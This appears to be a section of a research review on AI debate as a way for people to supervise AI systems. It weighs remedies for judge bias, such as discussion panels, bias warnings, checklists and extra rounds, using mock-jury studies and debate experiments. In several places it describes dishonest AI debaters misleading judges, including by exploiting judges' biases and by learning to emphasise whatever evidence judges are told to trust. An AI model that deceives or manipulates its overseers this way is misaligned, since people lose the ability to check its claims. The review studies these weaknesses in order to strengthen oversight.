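Jurors talk before they vote, and discussion might let a member who has noticed a flaw point it out to the others. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, lists this as an open question. It cites a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues in which short discussions in small groups greatly improved a crowd's numerical estimates. Carro and colleagues modelled their discussions on that study. Their groups had two to four participants, a neutral coordinator and three to ten minutes to talk.

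Discussion with other people made no measurable difference to accuracy. Six of the 127 judges corrected a wrong answer and seven abandoned a right one. If the judges are treated as independent, the true effect on accuracy was probably between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 5, so a large benefit is unlikely. Their average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In the other discussion condition, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, but wasn't told who or what they were talking to. Nine people corrected a wrong answer and six abandoned a right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

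Navajas's crowds estimated quantities, so a group could settle on a better answer between guesses that were too high and too low. A debate verdict has no such middle value, and when a group has to choose between two answers, the side with more supporters at the start usually wins. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 study of American juries, the majority on the first ballot prevailed in about nine cases out of ten.

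Mock jury studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether deliberation reduces bias. In 1978 Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller found that it weakened the effect of irritating behaviour by people in the courtroom, as jurors concentrated on the evidence they had in common. In 1990 Geoffrey Kramer, Norbert Kerr and John Carroll tested jurors who had seen prejudicial news reports before the trial. Deliberation strengthened the effect of the reports, and telling jurors to ignore the reports did not weaken it.

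Kerr and colleagues argued in 1996 that a group that follows its majority should amplify bias in close cases and reduce it in clear ones. Suppose a news report raises the share of jurors who favour conviction from 45% to 55%. Three-person juries deciding by majority would then convict 57.5% of the time instead of 42.5%, so the 10-point bias becomes 15 points. If the evidence is strong and the report raises the share from 85% to 95%, the juries' conviction rate rises from 93.9% to 99.3%, and the bias shrinks to about 5 points. An experiment by Kerr, Keith Niedermeier and Kaplan in 1999 supported this prediction.

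Most questions meant for AI debate look like close cases to the judge, so discussion among judges could easily make a shared bias worse. The exception is when a panel member who is right can prove it to the others. Claidière and colleagues found that a counterintuitive solution to a reasoning problem spread through groups once people could discuss it. The mock jurors who became better at recognising flawed research by deliberating could draw on a cross-examination that exposed the flaws. The participants in Carro and colleagues' discussions had read the same short debate and could not look anything up, so a member who was right could show the others little that they had not already seen.

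In the same experiment, AI judges on panels changed their answers more often when they were in the minority. The researchers gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic and let the judges discuss the debate for three rounds. In panels of three copies of one model, minority judges changed their answer 25% of the time and majority judges 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

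Panels of seven AI judges did better when their members differed. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels that mixed several models, while panels of identical models went from 51% to 48%. In the identical panels, judges in the minority gave up a true belief more often than a false one (16.5% against 8.6%). In the mixed panels, they gave up a false belief more often than a true one (27.8% against 11.1%). The researchers had also given the mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven had no reliable benefit for either type.

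### Considering the opposite

Some remedies are meant to change how one person judges. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested one in 1984 by repeating the experiment in which students read two conflicting studies of the death penalty. They told some students to be as fair and objective as a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite result. The first instruction did not help. Among students given the second, supporters and opponents of the death penalty no longer rated the studies in line with their opinions, and their views did not move further apart.

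The instruction to be fair probably failed because the students already thought they were being fair. The question about the opposite result gave them something specific to do. A debate judge could similarly ask whether a quotation would seem as convincing if it supported the other side.

A similar remedy is to have people think of arguments against their own view. In Siebert and Siebert's experiment on discredited evidence, writing such arguments changed beliefs only about a third as much as reading ones the researchers supplied. A debate already gives the judge opposing arguments, so asking the judge to think of more may add little. Asking for too many could backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they found the task hard.

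The rule also affects judges who start with the right answer. Suppose it makes an extra 10% of judges change their minds, whether they were right or wrong. If 60% of them were right to begin with, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. To raise accuracy, considering the opposite therefore has to help judges tell good arguments from bad ones, not just make them more likely to change their minds. None of the AI debate experiments described so far gave judges this instruction.

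### Warnings about bias

A warning is easy to give, and in Siebert and Siebert's experiment it worked about as well as writing counterarguments. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang (2010) found that a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect, given before people read a story, reduced their reliance on a claim that had been corrected but did not eliminate it. A general reminder that news reports may contain errors was less effective.

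The warning in these experiments targeted a known error, but in a debate either side may be using a misleading style. Liu and colleagues' judges were no more accurate when they spotted the styled side, and a successful warning might also lead judges to mark down an honest debater for using jargon.

*Can we trust the judge?*, an essay on an online forum, proposes more specific warnings. A third AI system would estimate how likely each claim is to exploit a human bias, then either withhold a risky claim or show it with a warning and ask the judge to think again. The essay acknowledges that the system could flag harmless claims and miss manipulative ones, and it reports no experiment. The system could also withhold true claims, since these can appeal to a bias too. In the Reno debate, the claim that Los Angeles is on the Pacific is true, and the honest debater needs the judge to understand why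 it does not settle the question.

### Telling judges which evidence to trust

Courts give jurors more detailed directions about evidence that people tend to misjudge. In 2012 New Jersey introduced an instruction that explains how eyewitnesses' memories fail and how the police can influence their choice of suspect. Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson tested it in 2015 on 335 mock jurors who watched a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The odds of conviction were about two and a half times as high with the standard instruction as with the new one. But jurors who heard the new instruction discounted the strong identification as much as the weak one.

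The instruction made jurors more sceptical but no more sensitive to the quality of the evidence. Opposing experts had the same effect in Levett and Kovera's experiment. Extra scepticism at least protects innocent defendants in a criminal trial, but it would leave a debate judge relying on what they already believed.

Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to particular kinds of evidence. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. The researchers point out that this is only a correlation. It does not establish that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate.

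Almost all the judges who cited physical evidence had read one of the two stories in which the true side spoke first. The 77% may therefore partly reflect easier debates or an advantage of speaking first. Telling judges of the other two stories to look for physical evidence might not have helped, because there was little they could have used.

The pattern also appears within a single story, *The Diamond Necklace*, but people wrote their explanations after reaching their verdicts. Anyone who had decided that the thief was guilty, for whatever reason, would naturally cite the heel marks in the carpet. More careful readers may also have been more likely to notice the marks and to reach the right verdict.

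To test the advice, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the judges. If accuracy without it were 51%, they would need about 770 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise. They would also have to include debates in which the physical evidence points to the wrong person, because a dishonest debater could learn to emphasise whatever evidence judges had been told to trust.

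### Checklists

A checklist tells judges what to examine without telling them which side to favour. Mock jury research offers some support for this approach. In 2013 Pawlenko and colleagues taught mock jurors to assess an eyewitness identification by looking in turn at how the police interviewed the witness, how they ran the identification and how well the witness could see the crime. These jurors convicted more often when the eyewitness evidence was strong than when it was weak, a distinction that jurors given other guidance did not reliably make.

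Liu and colleagues propose that debate judges rate how well each side supports its claims, whether its logic is valid and how it answers the other side before they give a verdict. They have not tested the idea. Judges could find some of these ratings as hard as the verdict itself. For example, a judge without a map can confirm that the dishonest debater answered a point about a coast, but not know that the answer was false. It might be more useful for judges to rate whether a claim rests on a verified quotation or whether the opponent disputed it, since they can check both in the transcript.

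Liu and colleagues also say that checklists have made verdicts more consistent between judges. Consistency is an advantage in court, where similar cases should get similar verdicts, but it does not make verdicts more accurate. On a panel it could even be harmful, because if every member uses the same list and the list leaves out something important, they will make the same errors and voting will no longer correct them.

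### Another round after a change of mind

The last rule changes the debate rather than the judge's reasoning. Michael and colleagues proposed requiring a further round whenever the judge has heard only one round or has just changed sides. In their debates, both debaters could see the judge's current probabilities and the comments the judge wrote between rounds. A debater who had just lost the judge's support would therefore know why, and could use the extra round to answer that reason.

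Based on their error counts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89% if another round had corrected all eight wrong verdicts in which the judge had stopped too early, without overturning any correct ones. Only two of the eight involved a change of sides, so a rule limited to those cases could have added at most slightly more than 1 percentage point.

Nobody has compared debates with and without such a rule. Khan and colleagues' debates had a fixed number of rounds, which does not guarantee a reply to the judge's latest reason, because a judge can change sides after the final round.

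The rule could also fail with judges who favour whoever spoke last. They might change sides after every round, and each change would require another round. Debate designers would have to limit the number of extra rounds and have both sides write the last one simultaneously, so that neither gets the final reply. To test the rule, researchers could randomly assign it to half the debates and count how many right verdicts the extra rounds overturned and how many wrong ones they corrected.
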